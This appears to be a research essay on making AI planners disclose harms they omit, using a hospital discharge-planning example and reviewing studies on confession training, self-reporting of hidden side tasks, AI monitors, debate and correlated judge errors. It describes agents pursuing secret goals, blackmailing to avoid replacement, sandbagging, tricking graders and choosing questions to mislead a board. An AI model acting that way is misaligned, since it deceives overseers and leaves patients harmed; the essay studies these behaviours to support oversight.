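Suppose the predictor gives honest probabilities for whichever event is named, and the network's guardrail blocks any plan that makes that event's odds ten times higher. If the event is "rural clinics lose appointments", and the discharge plan raises its chance from 10% to 98%, the odds go from 9 to 1 against to 49 to 1 in favour. That is a 441-fold increase, so the guardrail blocks the plan. If the event is "a patient dies after early discharge", and the plan raises its chance from 1% to 2%, the odds only roughly double and the guardrail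 lets the plan through.

Designers could name a broader event, such as "some patients lose access to care". But almost any change to a hospital has that effect, so the guardrail would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how to choose the event. They say defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

They prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. A predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the named harm too far even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Nobody can calculate either number directly, but they argue that both should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors.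 For example, a predictor might help a chatbot damage the mental health of 100 people by misjudging 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

The clinics need no such coordination. They lose their appointments if nobody asks the predictor about them, even if it never makes an error.

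### When a planner chooses the questions

A network would probably pair such a predictor with a separate planner that proposes schedules and sends it questions. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around their predictor to future work, so what follows is inference from the limits they state.

If the planner's developers still reward it for approval, it can select which questions to send the predictor instead of which forecasts to report. It can query the predictor about queues and operations and never about clinics. The board would then receive nine forecasts from a system with a deserved reputation for honesty, and might trust the record more than if the planner had written it alone.

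The planner could also choose the conditions attached to a question. The predictor might predict a 98% chance that the clinics lose appointments under the discharge plan, but only a 10% chance if the network also hired two nurses. A planner that didn't intend to hire the nurses could ask only for the second forecast, which would be accurate for that condition but misleading about the actual plan.

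Even a required question about clinics might not be enough if the planner can try many plans. Suppose the predictor mistakenly rates 1% of harmful plans as safe. If its errors are independent, a planner that submitted 1,000 harmful plans would be almost certain to find at least one that looked safe. Bengio and colleagues' bound doesn't cover scattered mistakes like these, because a predictor acting alone would be unlikely to combine them into a serious harm. But a planner can find them by keeping whichever plan looks best.

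The board would do better to write the questions itself and ask the predictor about the final plan after the planner has finished searching. It could first ask whether any service will lose more than 100 appointments. If the answer is yes and the network has 64 services, the board can find an affected one in six more questions by halving the group each time. The predictor doesn't need to volunteer harms if people can search its knowledge efficiently, but they still have to decide what kinds of harm to search for. The predictor's explanations might help, since Bengio and colleagues want it to list the statements behind a forecast. An explanation of why queues will shorten might mention the nurses' follow-up visits. It needn't mention the clinics' losses, because they also result from those visits but don't cause the shorter queues.

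### Training models to admit things when asked

Other researchers train ordinary language models to report their own misconduct. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In each, the model answers a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and a user then asks whether the answer was true. The model replies honestly.

They then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal and told it to keep that goal secret. In one task, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. They measured detection with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the questioning catches every hidden goal without false alarms. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having one, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. By asking further questions,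 they recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The generalisation from schoolroom mistakes to secret goals is impressive, but training changed only the model's answers. Before anyone questioned it, the model pursued its hidden goals and evaded monitoring about as often as it had without the training. It also made more denials when Li and colleagues replaced the opening multiple-choice question with more open ones, and questions about harm worked worst. A board that asked its planner an open question about harms would combine both weaknesses.

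Asking models about their general tendencies is even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would behave. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, and they understated their harmful behaviour. Asking how AI assistants in general would behave removed most of the understatement. A planner's assurance that it doesn't usually leave out harms would therefore be very weak evidence.

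Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that, when asked about four traits it hadn't been trained to have, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to them 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a planner invented harms at Llama's rate, its board would soon start ignoring the real ones it reported.

### Rewarding confessions

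*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a model to follow its main answer with a "confession", which a judge rewards only for honesty. A model that cheated on a task keeps whatever reward it got for the task and can earn a separate reward by admitting that it cheated.

They argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn that second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. It will learn to use the trick. If it then lies in its confession, it might again fool the judge half the time, but it can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that explanation more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

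Barak and colleagues tested a newer version of this training on several kinds of misconduct the training hadn't covered. Models that had misbehaved became more likely to say clearly that their misbehavior had made them fail an objective. On one test, in which models deliberately performed badly, confessions appeared to get worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases where a model admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

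The argument is weaker for omitted harms, because a judge can check an admission more easily than it can search for everything that is missing. Suppose a judge accepts a listed harm as genuine 80% of the time but notices a missing one only 10% of the time. A planner that lists the clinics then gets the honesty reward 80% of the time, while one that says nothing gets it 90% of the time, so silence is the easier way to earn it.

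The rewards are also harder to keep separate when the AI is a planner. A confession comes after the work, so it needn't affect the reward for the work. But a warning about the clinics is useful because it might make the board reject the plan. During training, developers could base the approval reward on the decision of an approver who hasn't seen the warnings. The planner would then lose no reward by disclosing harms, but it would also have no reason to propose less harmful plans.

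Confessions have a section for uncertainties and conflicts, including safety issues. This comes close to asking the model to volunteer what matters. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model might not confess to "questions we did not know to ask for". They think its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, may better reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by putting an honest persona in an add-on, which developers switch off during the model's normal work. Training the persona can't change how the main model behaves. A network could let its planner write the usual record, then switch on the persona and ask it what harms it expects. The persona wouldn't be under the same pressure to win approval, but developers would still have to train it on harms they could recognise.

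### Reporting misconduct unasked

The closest thing to volunteering is an experiment that trained agents to report themselves while they worked. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, built 45 artificial settings in which an agent had a user's task and a hidden side task. A labeller with knowledge of both tasks marked every action that served the hidden one, and the researchers inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each marked action. They then fine-tuned models on about 400 pairs of examples, so that the models habitually reported their covert actions.

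They tested the models in 15 other environments and measured how often an agent completed its hidden task undetected. The rate fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. False alarms were close to zero. Separate AI monitors, which saw only the agents' outputs and had a false-alarm rate of 5%, missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the self-reports caught.

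The habit also carried over to agents that nobody had told to misbehave. In one scenario, an agent managing a company's email discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and it could blackmail him or leak confidential information. Agents trained to report themselves completed fewer undetected attacks here too, and more training examples improved the result. Lee, Chen and Korbak note that this approach has a disadvantage compared with questioning, because the agent has to call the tool by habit, whereas a direct question puts pressure on it to be honest.

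These agents reported secret goals, but the hospital's planner may not have one. It is openly trying to shorten waiting times, and the clinics' losses are a side effect. The method would fit better if the network's instructions required the planner to record every serious harm it expected, because leaving one out would then be misconduct. Developers could build simulated hospital networks, have labellers mark the harms in each plan, and train the planner to record them without being asked. None of these experiments tested forecasts of side effects, but the results make the idea worth trying. The training would probably work best for the kinds of harm the labellers had marked, such as lost appointments. For other harms, the network would depend on the planner generalising the habit. The email agents' habit of reporting extended to misconduct that nobody had told them to commit, but the researchers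 had designed the scenario and knew which misconduct to look for.

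## What would make a missing harm visible?

A planner trained to report harms unprompted still controls the prediction record. A hospital network can also set up other ways to reveal harms the planner leaves out. The most obvious way is to have someone else write the list of effects.

### A list that the planner doesn't write

For particular diseases, medical researchers have agreed on core outcome sets, which list the outcomes that every trial of treatments for a condition should measure and report, as a minimum. Researchers can add other outcomes, but readers know which ones to expect and can see when one is missing. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, such sets can help deter selective reporting.

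The best-studied set is for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints. In 1994, the World Health Organization and an international league of rheumatologists approved seven outcomes: tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, the doctor's overall assessment, the patient's overall assessment, and blood markers of inflammation. Trials lasting a year or more were also supposed to X-ray the joints. *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years* (Kirkham, Boers and colleagues, 2013) checked 350 trials for the full set.

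| Type of trial | Measured the full set, up to 1994 | Measured the full set, after 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-modifying drugs, under a year | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Disease-modifying drugs, a year or more | 3 of 12 (25%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Alternative therapies, under a year | 2 of 13 (15%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Rehabilitation, under a year | 0 of 47 (0%) | 1 of 27 (4%) |

The average number of clinical outcomes per trial hardly changed after 1990, so researchers weren't simply measuring more of everything. Of the 24 drug researchers who measured the full set and told Kirkham and colleagues they had known about it in advance, 21 said it had directly influenced their choice of outcomes. But American and European regulators issued guidance on arthritis trials in the same period. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* notes that use of the set rose after regulators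 endorsed it in 1996 and 1998, so the set may have worked largely because of their endorsement.

Most lists have had less success. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, found studies of uptake for only 17 of 337 published sets. The share of trials that measured a full set ranged from 0% for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. In *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials* (2021), 93 of 95 trials in five major journals didn't report using a set. The barrier researchers mentioned most often was a preference for choosing their own outcomes. A hospital's board is in a stronger position than the people who wrote these lists, because it can refuse to consider a plan until every item has a forecast.

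A list of outcomes written by someone else can still leave out harms. None of the seven arthritis outcomes covers side effects of the treatment. In *The Core Rehabilitation Outcome Set for Single-Sided Deafness (CROSSSD) study*, a panel voted on outcomes for trials of treatments for deafness in one ear, and adverse events didn't get enough support to be included. Most of the clinical researchers thought these were important, but fewer patients and health professionals did. So inviting rural patients to help write the hospital's list might not be enough to get the clinics onto it.

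*Core outcomes in neonatology*, on the care of newborn babies, includes "adverse events" among its twelve outcomes. An open item like this prompts researchers to report harms that nobody named in advance, but they still decide which events to look for. *Protocol for a novel approach*, a plan for a core set in cancer surgery, warns that people who develop these sets have little guidance on including important harms. Its solution is to consider harms separately from benefits, so that the two don't compete for attention.

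### Questions chosen after the plan is fixed

A planner with access to the list of predicted outcomes can look for plans whose harms are not on it. If the list includes clinic appointments but not home visits, the planner can take nurses from home visits. The board could make this harder by fixing the plan before choosing which outcomes to ask about.

Chan makes the closest published proposal in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, though it concerns AI developers rather than planners. A developer submits a model to a regulator along with some test results. The regulator then writes new tests and describes them to the developer, who can't run them and has to predict whether the model will pass each one. A developer whose yes-or-no predictions are barely better than chance probably doesn't understand how the model will behave in the real world, so the regulator has reason to be more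 cautious.

Chan leaves open whether asking for predictions is worthwhile, because the regulator could run more tests instead. That is harder for a hospital, which can't try out a discharge plan many times before adopting it. Chan also warns that penalising optimistic predictions more heavily than pessimistic ones will encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. The scheme tests understanding rather than candour, so applying it to a planner that may be hiding something is an inference.

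Suppose the network has 64 services and wants to know about five measures for each, such as appointments and waiting times, over three periods, which gives 960 possible questions. A loss of appointments at two clinics would show up in six of them, one for each clinic in each period. If the board draws 100 questions at random once the plan is fixed, it has a 48% chance of drawing at least one of the six. A harm that affected more services would be easier to catch.

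An AI planner could answer all 960 questions cheaply, and software could pick out the worrying answers for the board, but measuring 960 outcomes a year later would cost much more. So it may be better to require every forecast and let the auditor draw the 100 to check. If blanks received a harsh default score, the planner would have to give a forecast for the clinics without being able to predict whether the auditor would check it.

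The planner could still lie. If it gave a 2% chance to a loss it considered 98% likely, its expected score on that question would worsen from 0.02 to 0.94. But because that question is one of 960, its expected average would worsen by only about 0.001. The auditor should therefore investigate any very wrong forecast individually instead of relying on the average.

If the planner answers only the drawn questions, it can also resubmit a harmful plan with slight changes until the draw misses the harm. A plan that harms the two clinics has a 52% chance of avoiding all six relevant questions. If the board rejected the plan and drew a new set of questions for each altered version, the planner would need only about two attempts, on average, to avoid all six. The board could prevent this by keeping the old questions for every revised plan and adding new ones. Drawing questions cannot reveal a harm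 that none of the 960 questions covers.

### A forecast for everything else

The board could cover the remaining harms by requiring one more forecast, the chance that the plan will cause at least one serious harm that isn't in the record. This idea is inferred from the Brier score, and the numbers below are illustrative, not experimental results. They assume that the planner expects no serious harms other than the two it has already identified, and that these two are independent.

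| Harm left off the list | Honest forecast of an unlisted harm | Expected score if honest | Expected score if the planner says 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More readmissions | 40% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Lost clinic appointments | 98% | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Both | 98.8% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

A planner that leaves out the readmissions can no longer avoid estimating the chance of some unlisted harm. It can give its honest estimate of 40%, or report 2% and expect a worse score. If it leaves out both harms, the board would learn from an honest forecast that something serious is almost certain to happen.

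The score gives the planner no reason to name the harm, because reporting 98.8% without naming anything has a better expected score than forecasting the readmissions separately. But a board that saw such a figure would ask what the harm was before approving anything. It would also have less need to assume the worst about whatever the record omits, because it would have the planner's own estimate.

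A planner seeking approval might still put the chance of an unlisted harm at 2% for every plan. If that figure were right, the chance of three or more such harms in twenty independent plans would be under 1%, so seeing that many would give the auditor good evidence against it. That evidence wouldn't show whether the planner had omitted the harms or failed to foresee them, but the board would know not to treat the list as complete.

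Much depends on what counts as serious. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reproduces a vaccine trial's definition, which is of a kind standard in clinical trials. An adverse event is serious if it causes death, puts the patient at risk of death at the time, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Researchers report other events in the same way if the patient needs treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Under this definition, a hospital readmission is serious but a lost clinic appointment isn't.

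The board should define what counts as a harm, because the planner could choose a definition that excludes the harms it expects. The definition should include thresholds such as "any service loses more than 100 appointments compared with last year". In a large hospital network, some service will get worse every year under any plan, so somebody other than the planner should also decide whether the plan caused the loss.

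The planner can also list harms so broadly that almost any harm counts as listed. An entry such as "some services may experience changes in activity" would cover the clinics, the readmissions and almost everything else. An auditor could count a harm as listed only if its entry gave a place, an amount and a date.

A harder problem is that the forecast can be scored only on harms that somebody finds. Suppose readmissions have a 40% chance of rising, but the auditor would notice only one rise in ten. The planner then gets its best expected score by forecasting 4%, the chance that readmissions rise and the auditor notices. It would be predicting the auditor's beliefs instead of the effects on patients, like the human simulator in the diamond example.

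### A rival that looks for omissions

The network could give the plan and the prediction record to a second AI and reward it for finding effects that the planner left out. The second AI would have to identify the risk to the clinics, then convince the board that the risk was real.

Language models are poor at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify text removed from a document. They did badly, and did worse when less was missing. They did much better when a marker showed where each piece of text had been removed, but nobody can mark the gaps in a prediction record without already knowing what is missing.

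Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI systems that check medical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes from doctors' consultations. In each pair, one note was sound and the other had a single error, either a missing fact or something added or altered. Eight versions of an AI judge read the transcripts and scored the notes. They gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered material, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

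Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote didn't solve the problem. Results improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. One such system caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of sound ones, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Even these methods missed most omissions, although Fox and colleagues gave them a transcript that contained every missing fact. A rival examining a discharge plan would have no such transcript and would have to work out the plan's effects for itself.

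In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models either to judge whether a particular item belonged in a set or to write out the whole set. The models were much better at judging than at listing. When they reviewed lists containing planted mistakes, they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

This suggests asking a rival specific questions instead of asking it what is missing. For each of its 64 services, the network could ask the rival whether the plan would take staff away. Chen and colleagues mostly tested models that answered immediately. Giving one strong model time to reason almost closed the gap when a simple rule defined the set, but did not reliably do so on harder programming tasks. No simple rule defines the important effects of a hospital plan, so even a rival with time to reason would probably benefit from specific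 questions.

Once the rival has named the clinics, the planner may argue that they will be fine. The board must then judge a debate between two systems that know more than it does. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people in a similar position. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

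Debate helped people, but it didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been due to chance. A board that delegated the decision to a weaker AI might therefore gain nothing from a debate. Human judges were still wrong about two times in five after the debate. Carro and colleagues also told the debaters what to argue about, so their results are weak evidence of whether a rival would think of the clinics.

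*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that criticism helped AI judges on programming and logic problems under two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. Both conditions held for three of the five pairs of models, and those three improved. In the other two, the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. A board that is warned about the clinics should likewise check the warning by ringing the clinics and asking how many nurses they need.

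A rival also has its own incentives. In early experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), critics learned to win by writing long answers, which the AI judge favoured, and the researchers had to restrict what critics could write. A rival rewarded for each harm it named might similarly list so many trivial effects that the clinics would be easy to miss. The network could reward the rival only for harms that later occurred, but then the rival would have little reason to mention the 2% chance of a death.

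### Rivals with the same blind spots

A second AI adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same factual claims, and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models make this error with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both do so is

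p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the chance if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra amount due to shared errors. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

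The formula also applies to overlooked harms. Suppose the planner and its rival each overlook 30% of serious harms. Both would miss the same 9% if their errors were independent, but 16.6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower this to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a rival that overlooks 15% of serious harms would lower it to 10.4%. In this example, halving the rival's miss rate helps the network more than reducing the correlation by 0.10.

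Using several rival AIs may not solve the problem, because their errors can be correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that n AI judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges built from small models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 came from different companies and were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

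Earlier studies had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as capability rose. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong and weak models, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%).

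These results matter most for unforeseen effects, where both systems may fail to think of the same harm. When the planner has deliberately left out a harm, a similar rival could help, because a copy of the planner rewarded for finding problems would start with the same latent knowledge, including the 98% forecast about the clinics. But it might also have the same trained habit of leaving such things out. A network could therefore use one rival that closely resembles the planner and another that doesn't. This is an inference, since none of these experiments involved a planner with something to hide.

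### Asking the same predictor afterwards

If the clinics lose appointments and the record doesn't mention them, the auditor still has to find out whether the planner expected the loss. When the board approves a plan, the network could store a copy of the AI model, its instructions and all the data it had used. A year later, the auditor could restore the copy and have it estimate the chance that the plan would make the clinics lose appointments. This proposal is also an inference.

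Unlike the board, the auditor knows which harm to ask about. But if the auditor asks only about clinics, a capable model may infer that something went wrong there and adjust its answer. To prevent this, the auditor could mix the question with forty others about harms that didn't occur. If the copy assigns a 98% probability to harm at the clinics and 3% to most of the others, the high answer is unlikely to be a reaction to the questioning.

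A high answer would show what the planner would have predicted if asked, but it wouldn't prove that the planner had considered the harm at the time and left it out. The household robot might put the chance of blown papers at 90% when asked about the wind, even if it hadn't considered the wind when it opened the window. The network should therefore also keep a log of the planner's original reasoning.

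| Copy's answer about the clinics | Log of the original planning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Mentions the loss | The planner omitted it |
| High | Doesn't mention it | The planner never asked itself, or left its expectation out of the log |
| Low | Mentions the loss as likely | The copy is concealing what the planner expected |
| Low | Doesn't mention it | The planner didn't foresee it, or the copy is concealing it |

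The second row includes wilful ignorance, where the planner hid no belief but the network still has reason to change how it plans.

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because no training method guarantees that the copy will answer honestly. A planner trained to win approval may also have learned to avoid blame. The auditor could look for evidence in the plan itself. If the schedule sent the clinics' only nurses on follow-up visits every Tuesday, the only day the clinics opened, a 1% forecast of lost appointments would be hard to believe. Gunsilius and colleagues reran analyses on altered data, and the auditor could do the same with the copy to see whether its plans changed when the clinics had spare nurses.

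This test would come too late for the clinics' patients, but it could protect others. If developers used the results in training, they would encourage the planner to record harms that an auditor might later trace to it, but the planner might also learn to keep such harms out of its reasoning. If the planner relied on live data or an outside company's model, the network would have to arrange to preserve them before anyone knew a harm had occurred.

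### Watching outcomes without a list

The auditor can't question the copy about a harm, or score the forecast of unlisted harm, until someone discovers that the harm has happened. Someone therefore has to monitor the outcomes without relying on the planner's list.

Medical trials look for harms by collecting two kinds of report. In a vaccine trial described in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, field workers visit participants daily for almost two weeks after each vaccination and ask about a fixed list of symptoms, such as fever and vomiting. These are called solicited events. Staff also record any other unwelcome medical event as an unsolicited event, whether or not the vaccine seems responsible. A clinician who doesn't know which vaccine the participant received then judges the cause from the timing and the participant's other conditions.

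This separates what happened from why it happened. The hospital network could similarly let patients, receptionists and nurses report anything that had got worse, and have someone outside the planning team look for causes later. A clinic receptionist who had never heard of the discharge plan could still report that the nurse no longer came on Tuesdays.

Open reporting is less useful for harms that people don't notice or don't connect with a cause. *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening* compared the harms reported in trials and systematic reviews of bowel cancer screening with those identified in a broader review. One type of harm was missing from all the randomised trials and four were missing from all the systematic reviews, so many people can study the same programme and all leave out the same harm.

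AI researchers have tried to define side effects without listing them. The simplest approach is to count everything a plan changes apart from its goal, but that treats moving a chair and breaking a vase alike. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues instead count what other people or systems can no longer achieve. They take a set of goals that others could have reached before the plan and give each a weight. The plan's side-effect score is the total weight of the goals that have become unreachable.

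In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, which animals then can't enter. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. If it takes another route and cleans up some of the oil, only one goal remains blocked and it scores 1. Klassen and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, which counts a goal as lost if the animal can no longer reach it by its planned path. When the truck takes the second route, the raccoon can still get to the fountain but has to go another way, so the stricter score is 2.

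For the hospital, one goal might be "a patient in this village can see a nurse within a week". The measure would show a loss whether the planner had taken the nurses, closed the building or cancelled the bus. The stricter version would also do so if patients could still see a nurse but had to travel to another town. A list of goals may therefore cover many more harms than a list of effects of the same length. But somebody has to choose the goals and their weights, and the planner could move harm to whatever they left out. The method also calculates its score from a model of the world, so the network would need a model that the planner couldn't distort.

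A system may also see an effect without recognising it as a harm. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a robot that can see the scratch it made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds. They compare ten methods for avoiding side effects, six of which are designed for effects the system can observe. People can supply the missing information, but Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that such feedback is expensive and may be late or biased. If the network heard mainly from city patients, it would learn about queues long before it learned about the clinics.

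### False alarms

A network that monitors everything will find many changes that are due only to chance. Suppose it tracks 200 unrelated measures, none of which the discharge plan affects, and tests each one at the 5% level. About ten will, by chance, appear to have changed. With two-sided tests, about five of these will look like harms and five like improvements. A planner could dismiss the loss at the clinics as another false alarm.

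The standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which leaves at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. But it also makes the tests miss more real harms. Suppose the loss of appointments is three times as large as the typical random error in measuring it. A single test at the 5% level would detect the loss 85% of the time, but the corrected test would detect it only about 25% of the time.

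A better approach may be to treat the first alarms as provisional and test only those measures again on new data. About one in twenty of the ten false alarms would recur, leaving half a false alarm on average. If the second test were as sensitive as the first, both tests would detect a harm like the loss at the clinics 72% of the time. But the clinics would spend longer without nurses while the network collected the new data.

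A planner might also avoid detection by spreading harm thinly. Taking one appointment a month from each of fifty clinics could do as much damage as taking fifty from one, but no single measure would change much. The auditor could look for this by adding up related measures, such as all rural appointments, as well as testing them separately. Comparing the network with similar ones that hadn't adopted the plan would also help to distinguish the plan's effects from those of a bad winter.

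### Harms that arrive late or can't be undone

Monitoring is least useful when a harm appears after it stops. Patients who miss routine blood tests may not become ill for years. By then, the network may have replaced the planner and changed its schedules several times. The deafness study lists short follow-up among the reasons trials may miss long-term harms.

Some harms are also permanent by the time anyone can measure them, like the loss of a clinic that can't reopen after a year without nurses. Goals like those Klassen and colleagues use might give an earlier warning. The network could check each month whether it could still reopen a clinic within four weeks. It might lose that ability before the number of appointments had clearly fallen.

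The board could also require the planner to put reversible steps first. It might lend the clinics' nurses to the hospital for two months and check the results before letting the network give up a building. This works for harms that appear within two months. A planner that knew when the checks were could arrange for the damage to come later. The auditor should therefore draw some of the dates at random after the board approves the plan, and keep checking for some time after the plan ends.
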